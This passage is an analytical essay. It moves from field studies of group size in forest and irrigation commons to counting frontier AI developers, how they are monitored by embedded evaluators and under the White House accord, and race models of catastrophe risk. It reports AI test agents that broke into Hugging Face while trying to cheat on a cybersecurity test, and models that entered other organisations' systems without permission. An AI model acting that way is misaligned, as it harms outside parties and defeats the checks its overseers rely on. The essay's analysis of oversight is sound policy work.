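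The forest curve passes the test at the upper end only because of group sizes for which there is hardly any data. Lind and Mehlum allow a narrower range when a researcher wants to be sure the decline isn't marginal. At 12 households, the curve's downward slope is only 1.4 times its standard error, and it fails the test. The patrol result also weakens when distance is the instrument for group size, and the squared term falls just below the usual threshold for significance.

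Yang and colleagues made one check that bears on Simonsohn's objection. They added the cube of group size to the forest regression, which lets the curve fall more gently than it rises, or not fall at all. The cubic term was far from significant. This is mild evidence against a simple levelling-off, but the sample had so few large groups that a cubic term would have been hard to detect.

The two-lines test needs the original parcel data, and its falling line would depend on the minority of parcels with more than about nine households. I expect the rise to hold up under this test, but I'm not confident that the fall would.

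The 28 Kumaon councils look less suited to testing for a curve. The article lists each council's budget, so a two-lines test is possible, but with only three villages above 100 households, the second line would depend mostly on differences among medium villages. Agrawal and Yadama's survey is a much better candidate. Half of its 279 councils had 70 or more households, which would put about 140 on the falling side of the curve. If guarding drops off in large villages, the drop should be visible in those data.

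Neither test can be run on the Trentino records. Both could be run on Varughese's 18 groups, but those groups' results mostly improve with size, so there is no decline at larger sizes to confirm.

### Other ways to get a hump

A curve that passed both tests could still be caused by something other than group size. Reverse causation is one possibility, since success can change the size of a group. *Market access and community size influence pastoral management*, a study of grazing on high wetland pastures in Bolivia, shows how hard it is to identify the cause. Herds from larger communities spent more time on the pastures, which might mean that larger groups overuse them. But communities were also larger where there was more pasture, which can support longer grazing, and the study's model couldn't separate the two explanations.

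This problem doesn't apply to Wolong, because officials assigned the groups. It applies only in part to Kumaon, where the villages existed before their councils. A well-run council can't have created a large village there, though it might persuade families to stay. The problem does apply to Trentino, because communities decided whom to admit.

Both studies that found a curve cover a limited range of group sizes. The Kumaon sample has few groups at the sizes where the decline should appear, and the Wolong sample has none above 16 households. The two ranges overlap only between 10 and 16 households, where Wolong's curve is falling and Kumaon's has barely started to rise. If the same curve applied in both places, one of those findings would have to be wrong. More likely, the turning point depends on how each place pays for monitoring.

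The third worry is the amount of resource per household. In Kumaon, small villages had more of it, and no published regression for the 28 councils separates its influence from that of group size. In Wolong, officials aimed to keep the area per household similar, but it varied widely among the mapped parcels, averaging 33 hectares with a standard deviation of 27. The forest regression controlled for area per household and found that it had no significant effect.

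Considering outside funding reverses the ranking of the two studies, making Kumaon's the stronger evidence. Kumaon's councils had to find most of their own money, so their budgets reflect what villagers were willing and able to pay. In Wolong, the state paid households, and larger groups got more. Pay had a correlation of 0.52 with group size, compared with 0.21 for distance. The forest regression left pay out.

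The choice of outcome can move the peak or remove it. Yang and colleagues measured patrol days per household. A rough calculation from their coefficients puts the peak in *total* patrol days at about 13 households instead of nine, because total labour keeps rising for a while after labour per household starts to fall. Effort per household is the better measure in Wolong, where larger groups had more land to cover. But Kumaon's headline measure is the total budget, so comparing its peak with Wolong's means comparing a total with an average. Kumaon's medium villages also led on budget per household, which makes the two cases easier to compare. The data on Kumaon's 28 councils include no measure of the trees.

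| Rival explanation | Kumaon, 28 councils | Wolong | Middle Hills of Nepal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success changes group size | Escapes in part | Escapes | Exposed |
| Truncated range | Exposed | Exposed above 14 | Wide range, but only 18 groups |
| Resource per household | Exposed | Mostly escapes | Exposed |
| Outside funding | Mostly escapes | Exposed | Unclear |
| Choice of outcome | Exposed | Mostly escapes | Escapes in part |

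The Kumaon and Wolong studies have largely different weaknesses, so a single flaw is unlikely to have produced the hump-shaped curve in both. This slightly strengthens the case that mid-sized groups do best, but it doesn't support any particular turning point.

### Counting the results

Yang and colleagues sorted 17 earlier works by the effect of group size each argued for. All four works they call ambiguous are theoretical, and those that favour larger groups include research on Chinese Wikipedia and on candy bars. Only about six concern people managing forests. Of these, three support a curve, one finds that larger groups do better, and two find no effect. Two of the three that support a curve use the Kumaon councils, and the third is Poteete and Ostrom's review, so together they amount to much less than three independent findings.

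A second count covers twelve of the forest and irrigation studies described in earlier sections. It excludes studies that measured size only by land or by number of villages. Each study has one entry, for its main result.

| | Larger groups do worse | Larger groups do better | Mid-sized groups do best | No clear effect | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 17 works sorted by Yang and colleagues | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
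| Seven forest studies | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Five irrigation studies | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Some of these entries are debatable. Agrawal and Yadama's survey counts as "no clear effect" because of its forest ratings, but it would count as "larger groups do better" if guards were the measure. Gautam's eight groups in Nepal count as "do worse" because of the forests shared by more than 300 households, but Yang and colleagues list a later paper of his as finding no effect.

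The bigger problem with any such count is that most of the twelve studies could not have found a curve. Only the studies of the 28 councils, Wolong and Gautam's eight groups are known to have looked for one. All three found some sign of it, although Gautam found it in only one of several measures. We can't infer from these three how often a curve would appear if every study looked for one, because researchers who tried a squared term and found nothing may not have reported it.

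Experiments offer larger samples but are less like managing a real forest. In a public goods game, players choose how much of their money to put into a shared pot, which the experimenter enlarges and divides equally. *Smaller Saami Herding Groups Cooperate More in a Public Goods Experiment* reports that result for reindeer herders, but it also cites a meta-analysis by Balliet and Lange of such games in 18 countries, in which group size had no significant effect. The type of good also seems to matter. According to *The Mode of Communication as a Driver*, contributions tend to rise with group size in public goods games but not in common-pool games, perhaps because common-pool resources are scarce. The average effect across both kinds of game could therefore be near zero even if group size affects each kind differently.

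Reviews of the commons literature tend to address a broader question. *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons*, a scoping review, connects its findings to Ostrom's principles and makes the point that members must know each other to agree on who belongs. This is relevant to size because strangers are more common in large groups, but it doesn't identify a turning point. The Social-Ecological Systems Meta-Analysis Database, which codes case studies in a common format, lists the article by Agrawal and Goyal, but unregistered visitors cannot view that record.

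To settle the matter, a review would have to record, along with the sign of each result, the smallest and largest group sizes in each study, the number of groups near each end, whether the outcome was a total, an average or the state of the resource, and whether the researchers fitted anything other than a straight line. Where the original data survive, as they partly do for Wolong, the reviewers could run the two-lines test themselves.

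## How many frontier AI developers there are and who monitors them

Applying these findings to AI companies requires counting the companies first. A forest council keeps a list of its households, but there is no agreed list of frontier AI developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability. In late 2026 there were between five and about twenty, depending on the definition.

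### What the developers share

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The agents were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Mascellino (2026) writes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta has also disclosed a testing incident.

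Such incidents can damage safety, public trust and the political freedom to operate, which every developer depends on. A model that escapes from one company can harm anybody. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes how the Hugging Face attack shook the whole field and drew public attention to the risk of catastrophe. The US Federal Trade Commission has opened a probe of the whole industry, although any one company's incident may not have caused it.

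Public trust and political leeway loosely resemble a common-pool resource. No developer can stop a careless rival from relying on the public's trust, and the rival's accidents reduce that trust for everyone else. But customers may switch to a more careful company, so a competitor can gain from an accident. Governments can also act against the offender alone. In November 2026, California sued only OpenAI, and its attorney general said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The developers share the damage most evenly when a government responds with a rule that binds them all.

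### Counting by compute and by law

Regulators often define advanced models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, usually written as FLOP. The EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as posing a systemic risk unless its developer shows otherwise. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses a threshold ten times higher, 10²⁶ FLOP.

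The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. If the trend continued, there would be around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A developer may release several of these models. If each had released three to five, 30 models would mean 6 to 10 developers.

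More developers also cross a fixed threshold every year, because training runs keep getting bigger. A company could cross 10²⁶ FLOP in 2030 and still be far behind the best. The count would rise even if the number of companies competing for the lead stayed the same.

Companies don't always publish their training compute, so researchers have to estimate it. To find models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by lesser-known developers, Epoch AI looked for models that scored as well on common tests as the weaker models known to be above that threshold, such as the original GPT-4. It also searched leaderboards that focus on Chinese models. This method could miss a model that nobody had tested publicly, and it becomes less reliable as developers learn to reach the same scores with less compute.

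California also reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue, counting affiliated companies. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, largely follows California's approach. Revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is, since a young company with rich investors could train a leading model before it had many customers. But the revenue requirement spares small companies that could hardly afford the paperwork.

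Neither the EU's threshold nor California's comes with a list of the companies it covers, so any count is an inference. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI probably meet both of California's conditions. Alibaba and ByteDance, two large Chinese technology companies, have more than enough revenue, so whether they qualify depends on how much compute they have used. Even if they do, California may not be able to enforce its law against them.

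### Counting by membership and signature

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year, bringing its membership to six. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia.

The two lists of six companies share only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so together they contain eight. Nvidia trains its own models but mainly sells chips to the others. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting without signing.

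An older pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, has more signatories. Sixteen companies signed it around the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. They include Samsung and IBM, which few people would place at the frontier, and three Chinese companies, Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax. Signing shows that a company was willing to make a promise, which may have little to do with whether it has the best models.

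Membership lists also go out of date. Inflection AI once trained a model that Epoch used, alongside GPT-4, as a reference point for its 10²⁵ search. In March 2024, Microsoft hired two of Inflection's founders and most of its staff, but Inflection still signed the Seoul commitments two months later. SpaceX took over Musk's xAI in 2026, which changed a name on the list but not the number of developers.

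### How far behind are Chinese and open-weight developers?

Counting the companies within a few months of the best model fits the word "frontier" most closely, but the count depends on how many months one allows. In January 2026, Epoch estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. A three-month limit would exclude the Chinese developers, while a limit of about a year would usually include the best of them. By a rough count, the longer limit would add at least six companies (DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot AI, Zhipu and MiniMax) to the five American ones.

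Open-weight models have trained parameters that anyone can download and run. Epoch estimated in October 2025 that the best of them were about three months behind the best models of any kind. The two estimates are not fully consistent, because many of the leading open-weight models of 2025 were Chinese. They probably differ because they use different methods and cover different periods. Both also predate most of the models released in 2026, so they are a guide to the usual gap but don't measure the gap at the end of that year.

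| Definition | Count | Main problem with the count |
|---|---|---|
| Accord signatories, leaving out Nvidia | 5 | Leaves out every Chinese developer |
| Frontier Model Forum, founders and the two that joined in 2024 | 6 | Leaves out xAI |
| All accord signatories | 6 | Leaves out Microsoft and Amazon |
| Developers with a model above 10²⁶ FLOP | Perhaps 6 to 10 | Inferred from a projection of models |
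| Developers within about a year of the best model | At least 11 | Depends on an average lag that varies a lot |
| Signatories of the Seoul commitments | 20 | Includes companies far from the frontier |

Open-weight models make it easier for developers to enter the field and harder to count them. A company can download one, train it further on its own data and offer something close to the frontier without crossing a compute threshold for a full training run. Excluding users is then very hard, because the original developer can't take the model back from someone who misuses it.

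### Laws and government institutes

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state. Both laws leave most of the testing to the developer.

Some American lawmakers want licensed outsiders to do more of the monitoring. Fathom, a policy nonprofit, proposed in 2025 that the government license independent verification organisations to check whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, describes two bills that California's governor signed in September 2026, one creating a framework for such organisations and the other a state registry of AI auditors. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act,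 has a similar provision. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that without government oversight evaluators could come to depend on the companies for revenue and start approving whatever they are shown.

Government institutes also test models, usually before release. The newsletter Superintelligence reported that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had made testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and that Microsoft had signed an agreement with the UK's AI Security Institute on the same day as its American one. Taxpayers fund these institutes, so the institutes don't need the developers' money, but they do need the developers' cooperation to see a model before its release.

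### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise, offering "employee-like access". Evaluators inside a company can look at training data and internal records, while outside testers usually see only the finished model.

Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving this access to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risk, but it can require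 narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise in public without revealing what they cover.

In November, METR published its first assessment under the new access, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions freely and list the kinds of evidence that were missing, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. Competition between developers thus limits what the public can check, even when the evaluator has seen everything it needs.

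OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

| Evaluator | Company | Task | Team or duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risk assessments | Six people |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Review of the chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Not published |
| Faculty, part of Accenture | Anthropic | Testing safeguards and model behaviour | Not published |
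| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models secretly undermine their developers' control | Six people for four months |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run, and the monitoring of models | Not published |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | Not published |

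The short projects at OpenAI are more like inspections than permanent supervision. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an on-site review of tests OpenAI runs after the main training. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) covers training, testing and internal use, but under "scoped rules of access". Goodfire writes mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its work is more like a contractor's than an auditor's.

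Access to staff is the main point of dispute. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told reporters that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who haven't been approved in advance, and that the industry has no standards yet for this kind of work. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

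Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. The comparison with Anthropic supports that conclusion, at least for METR's work there. Employees may also be wary of talking to assessors. In October, OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this.

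### Who pays the evaluators

METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, more than five times its total contributions for 2024. It took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. But it has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and placing six people at each of the accord's six signatories would take 36 of them, not counting anyone needed to monitor Chinese developers.

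Accenture has far more people, but Anthropic pays it directly. The two companies already ran a joint business group, and each expects to invest at least a billion dollars in AI safety over five years. Anthropic's own criteria state that an evaluator shouldn't hold equity in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially. Accenture may be large enough not to depend on the fee, but it still has a commercial reason to keep Anthropic happy. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess.

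Anthropic acknowledges there is no settled way to fund this work, and thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. A pooled fund would make an evaluator's income less dependent on one company's goodwill, but someone would still have to decide how much each developer pays.

### The White House accord

The six signatories agreed to four layers of control. Each company would monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of independent board members oversee all of this. The accord creates no legal duties. President Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

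Each company also chooses its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could pass after very different examinations. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could become a form of mutual monitoring, but none of the four layers has one developer inspect another.

On 3 December, officials met representatives of the signatories to set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists SpaceX in place of xAI. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to adopt minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have a board committee review compliance by that date, so each company's own directors would be the first to judge whether it has kept its promise.

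## What the field results predict for the number of AI developers

Economists have modelled races between different numbers of AI developers, but nobody seems to have applied the group-size findings from forests and canals to AI. The nearest work is a Montreal AI Ethics Institute discussion of collective action in AI, according to which cooperation should be easier where developers' interests align, as in building common platforms, than in a race. Any advice on the number of AI developers that is based on village studies is therefore an inference from one field to another.

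### Fitting the guard model to AI companies

In Agrawal and Goyal's model, households keep paying for a forest guard only if the forest is worth at least *c*/*p* to each of them, where *c* is the fee and *p* is the chance of keeping a non-payer out. Very small villages fail because they can't raise the guard's wage. Frontier AI developers have enough revenue to avoid this problem. If an evaluator cost a million dollars a year, a company at California's threshold of 500 million dollars in revenue would spend 1.2 percent of it on a team of six. One developer could pay for the team alone, so the cost sets no minimum number of developers.

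Delay is a much larger cost. If evaluators find a problem, the company may have to postpone a release while its rivals go ahead. Suppose that public trust is worth 10 billion dollars a year to a developer, and that the developer might lose it by refusing to let evaluators in. To avoid their 6 million dollar fee, the developer would refuse only if the chance of losing that trust were below 0.06 percent. If letting them in also caused a delay costing 2 billion dollars, it would refuse whenever the chance was below about 20 percent.

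This probability corresponds to *p* in the forest. A company that refuses evaluators still benefits from the public's trust in AI, unless customers or governments single it out. They have one more company to check each time a developer enters, and they may never notice one that builds on a downloaded open-weight model. So *p* probably starts low and falls as developers enter.

In Kumaon, bigger villages did better up to a point because more households shared the forest guard's wage. Five AI developers that shared one team of evaluators would each save $4.8 million, far less than a delay would cost them. AI developers would therefore gain almost nothing from sharing costs among more members, but they would still face the problems that made the largest groups do worse.

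Sharing an evaluator also helps protect its independence. A forest guard mostly watches people who don't pay him, so those who do pay want him to be strict, but an AI evaluator watches the company that pays it, which may prefer a lenient one. An evaluator with a single client could lose its whole income by annoying that client, while one with five equal clients would lose a fifth. But public funding would protect its independence without requiring more developers.

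Monitoring also takes more work with each additional developer. At six evaluators per developer, five developers need 30 evaluators and twenty need 120. METR has fewer than 50 staff, so it could cover eight developers at most. Applied to AI, the forest model mostly predicts that fewer developers are easier to monitor. It gives little reason to expect that a mid-sized number is best.

### What villages can tell us about five to twenty companies

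Applying the best group sizes from the field directly to companies gives contradictory advice. In Kumaon, groups of 61 to 80 households did best, which would mean the world needs dozens more frontier developers. The peak in Wolong would put the ideal number at eight or nine. In the Middle Hills of Nepal, the largest groups did best, which would suggest hundreds of developers.

The Kumaon villages had between 10 and 175 households, so even twenty companies would be only as large as one of the smaller villages. Those villages did badly because they were poor, a problem that frontier developers don't have. A group of five companies would be smaller than any of the Kumaon villages. Wolong's groups were closer to that size, but officials formed them and paid them to patrol.

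Unlike the AI companies, the villagers also lived under the same law, had a council that could fine them and expected to remain neighbours. The leading AI developers are in at least two rival countries, and no single authority can fine them all. Developers are also very unequal. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) argues that shared responsibility mustn't dilute the accountability of the leading developers and states, which have far more power than the rest to make development safe. If power is that concentrated, the number of companies that have to cooperate may be smaller than the total number of developers.

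The reasons behind the field results apply to AI developers better than the group sizes do. Gibson, Williams and Ostrom found that regularly monitored forests tended to be healthier, which is a reason to ask who will enforce a rule before asking how many companies it covers. In Wolong, households shared a penalty for logging unless they reported the logger. A regulator could similarly suspend training at all the leading developers after a serious hidden incident, except at any that had reported it. Each would then have a reason to watch the others, although companies can see much less of one another's work than neighbours in a forest can.

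### One failure may be enough

Damage to a forest is the sum of many small harms. If one household in a village of 70 cuts twice its share of wood, the village's total cut rises by about 1.4 percent, and the trees can recover. A council does well if it persuades nine households in ten to keep the rules.

With AI, a single developer's failure could be enough to cause a disaster. Suppose each developer has an independent 2 percent chance of causing one in any year. The chance that at least one of *n* developers does so is

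1 − 0.98*ⁿ*

If each developer independently has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is 9.6 percent with five developers and 33 percent with twenty. To keep the total risk of twenty developers no higher than that of five, each would have to cut its own risk to about 0.5 percent.

The 2 percent is invented, and the assumption of independence is doubtful. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) assumes that risks are positively correlated across companies, because developers build their models in similar ways. If every developer's system has the same hidden flaw, a second developer adds no new danger. The table compares independent risks with two other cases. In one, all developers share a 1 percent risk, and each has a separate 1 percent risk of its own.

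| Developers | Independent risks | Half the risk shared | Fully shared risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 5.9% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 10.5% | 2.0% |
| 20 | 33.2% | 19.0% | 2.0% |

More developers never lower the danger in this calculation, but they add much less to it when they share the same flaws.

Good monitoring also depends on how many developers it reaches, not only on how much it reduces the risk at each. Suppose monitors reduce the risk at nine of ten developers from 2 percent to 0.2 percent but have no access to the tenth. If the developers' risks are independent, the total risk falls from 18.3 to 3.7 percent, and more than half of the remaining risk comes from the unmonitored developer.

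The one-failure argument applies only to accidents so severe that nobody could repair the damage or stop it spreading, and most AI accidents are less severe. The incidents that developers disclosed in 2026 damaged other organisations and the industry's reputation. Damage to reputation adds up, much as cutting wood gradually depletes a forest.

### How rivals affect safety in a race

So far, we have assumed that each developer's risk stays at 2 percent however many rivals it has. Researchers use models of races to study whether rivals would make a developer less careful. The best-known early model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), has *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI.

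Each team's capability is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and *μ*. The team chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. Capability decides the race when *μ* is large, but a team can gain a lot by taking fewer precautions when *μ* is small.

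A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. With *e* = 0, it doesn't care who wins, and with *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. Suppose first that no team knows how capable anybody is, including itself, and that all of them choose the same safety level. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, two things happen:

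- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win, so its expected gain is *εse*/*μ*.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by *ε*. Its expected loss is *ε*/*n*.

The gain and loss balance when

*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. An extra team lowers everyone's safety because each team is less likely to win, and so loses less by being reckless, while the gain from overtaking a rival is unchanged.

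In the second case, each team knows its own capability but not the others'. A team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take the biggest risks. In the third case, everyone knows everyone's capability. The strongest team wins and needs only enough speed to stay ahead of the second, so its safety level is the gap between their capabilities divided by *e*. This gap is usually smaller when there are more teams.

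The table gives the chance of disaster from their formulas, with *μ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5.

| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 4.7% | 12.0% |
| 3 | 0% | 3.1% | 17.2% |
| 4 | 0% | 3.1% | 22.1% |
| 5 | 0% | 4.0% | 26.5% |
| 7 | 0% | 12.5% | 34.4% |
| 10 | 20.0% | 33.9% | 44.0% |
| 20 | 60.0% | 63.7% | 64.2% |

In the middle column, a race between three or four teams is safer than one between two or ten, which is the pattern researchers looked for in forests. Adding teams has two opposing effects. A team of any given capability takes greater risks, but the winner is less likely to be a weak team, and weak teams are the ones that take big risks.

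This is a weak case for three or four developers. The best number of competing teams rises from two when *μ* is 2 to five when *μ* is 6, and nobody knows what *μ* is for real AI companies. Extra teams help only where the danger is already low. Going from two teams to five raises the risk if *μ* is below about 3.8, and at 3.8 the risk is only about 5 percent. A lone team would be safer than any of these races because it has no competitor to give it a reason to skimp on safety. Armstrong and his co-authors concluded that merging teams would usually help. They thought splitting teams would help only in very specific situations, and only if the new teams didn't know each other's capabilities.

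The table also shows that, with five teams, the risk rises from 4 to 26.5 percent when everyone's capability becomes public. Monitoring that reports how close each developer is to its rivals could therefore make a race more dangerous, but the model leaves out reports on safety. *Information Hazards in AI Races*, a later paper on the same question, finds that public information is worse only in highly decisive races, where a small lead nearly guarantees victory.

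### Later models and experiments

In most recent models, more rivals make an AI race riskier. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more companies, more of it goes to speed. Above a critical number of companies, they keep racing even though they expect winning to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win. *The Suicide Region* (2025) uses similar reasoning and proposes making companies liable for enough of the damage that waiting becomes worthwhile.

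The number of companies also changes the effect of other policies. Giving each company more resources always speeds up development, but in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, whether this raises or lowers the danger depends on whether the number of companies is above or below the critical number. With few competitors, extra resources can leave more room for safety work. This is a reason to find out how many companies a limit on computing power will apply to before judging it.

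Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts numbers on the effect. In his model, *N* labs choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out every lab's stake, and a lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize. A lab accepts another month of delay only if that month cuts the total hazard (the monthly risks added up) by at least

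*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. The first term grows with *N* because each lab counts only its own share of the hazard that its speed adds. The second term grows because each lab has more rivals to take the prize from. With Gan's values, the minimum is 5.0 percent for two labs, 8.3 for three and 10.6 for four.

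| Scenario | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the dangerous period (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three labs under a common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Three labs under a common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

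Gan took the 75 percent for three labs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the strength of the contest so that three labs would spend half their computing power on research. The model's risk figures are therefore not forecasts. The risk is the same for four labs as for five only because both reach the model's ceiling of 95 percent.

Gan assumes that adding a lab doesn't add to the total hazard if everyone keeps the same pace. The increase from 53 to 81 percent therefore comes entirely from labs going faster, unlike in the one-failure arithmetic above, where each added lab is another possible source of disaster. He also tried a version in which each lab brings its own hazard. In that version, the contest's incentive to race peaks at three labs and then declines, because the prize becomes a smaller part of the industry's value, but the total risk still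 rises with every lab up to five.

In the last two rows, three labs follow a common rule. A rule that delays them by at most a year does slightly better than removing one lab, and a rule with no limit on delay does far better. This fits well with Ostrom's view that rules can make up for an awkward group size. But the rule has to bind all three labs. If only one slows to the coordinated pace, the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule achieves.

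In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), even two companies can race until disaster is certain. A company that stops developing keeps its existing profits but can't restart. If companies see immediately when a rival stops, they all stop at a limited level of technology, however many there are, because they know the last one still racing would choose to stop there. If a company finds out only after a long delay that a rival has stopped, stopping first is unattractive, and the race may never end.

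Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that suspect a rival will never stop. If the suspicion is strong enough, they always race to ruin. Their model has only two companies, but the problem probably grows with the number. If each rival independently had a 5 percent chance of never stopping, a developer's chance of facing at least one such rival would be 5 percent with one rival, 18.5 percent with four, and 62 percent with nineteen.

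Experiments provide little evidence about how the number of rivals affects risk-taking. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played in pairs, choosing in each round between a safe step and a faster, riskier one. Players were more likely to take the risky step after their opponent had, and tended to take it more often when they were behind. Larger races put more players behind the leader, so they might lead to more risk-taking. But these results were exploratory, and the data did not support the study's preregistered hypotheses.

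*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of players, using AI models in place of people. In races of three to five players, the share of unsafe choices didn't rise or fall steadily with the number of players, and the pattern differed between models. Some models also lost track of the state of the game. These results show how particular chatbots play a game, and are a poor guide to how a company's directors would act.

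### One project, a few or many?

The case for a single project is strongest on accidents. A lone developer has nobody to race and only one set of staff and computers to watch. If each developer has a 2 percent annual risk of an accident, five independent developers have a combined risk of 9.6 percent. Carelessness or abuse of its position would have to add about 7.6 percentage points to a lone developer's annual risk to make it as dangerous as the five. If developers share half their risks, that figure falls to about four points.

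The main dispute is whether a single project would add that much danger. Nobody could compare its safety claims with a rival's, and whoever ran it could use the technology against everyone else. Konwinski makes a version of this argument in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026). He thinks power is already gathering in a few closed labs because of the cost of computing and the incentives of those who run them, and he points out that universities can hardly get access to the most advanced systems. His essay is an opinion piece and doesn't estimate the size of the danger. The race models leave this danger out, which biases them towards a single project.

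A single project also might not remain the only one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 research programmes on human-level AI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most were probably far from the frontier. But if the American companies merged, Chinese developers would remain, and two national projects could enter the two-player race that Fudenberg and Koh describe.

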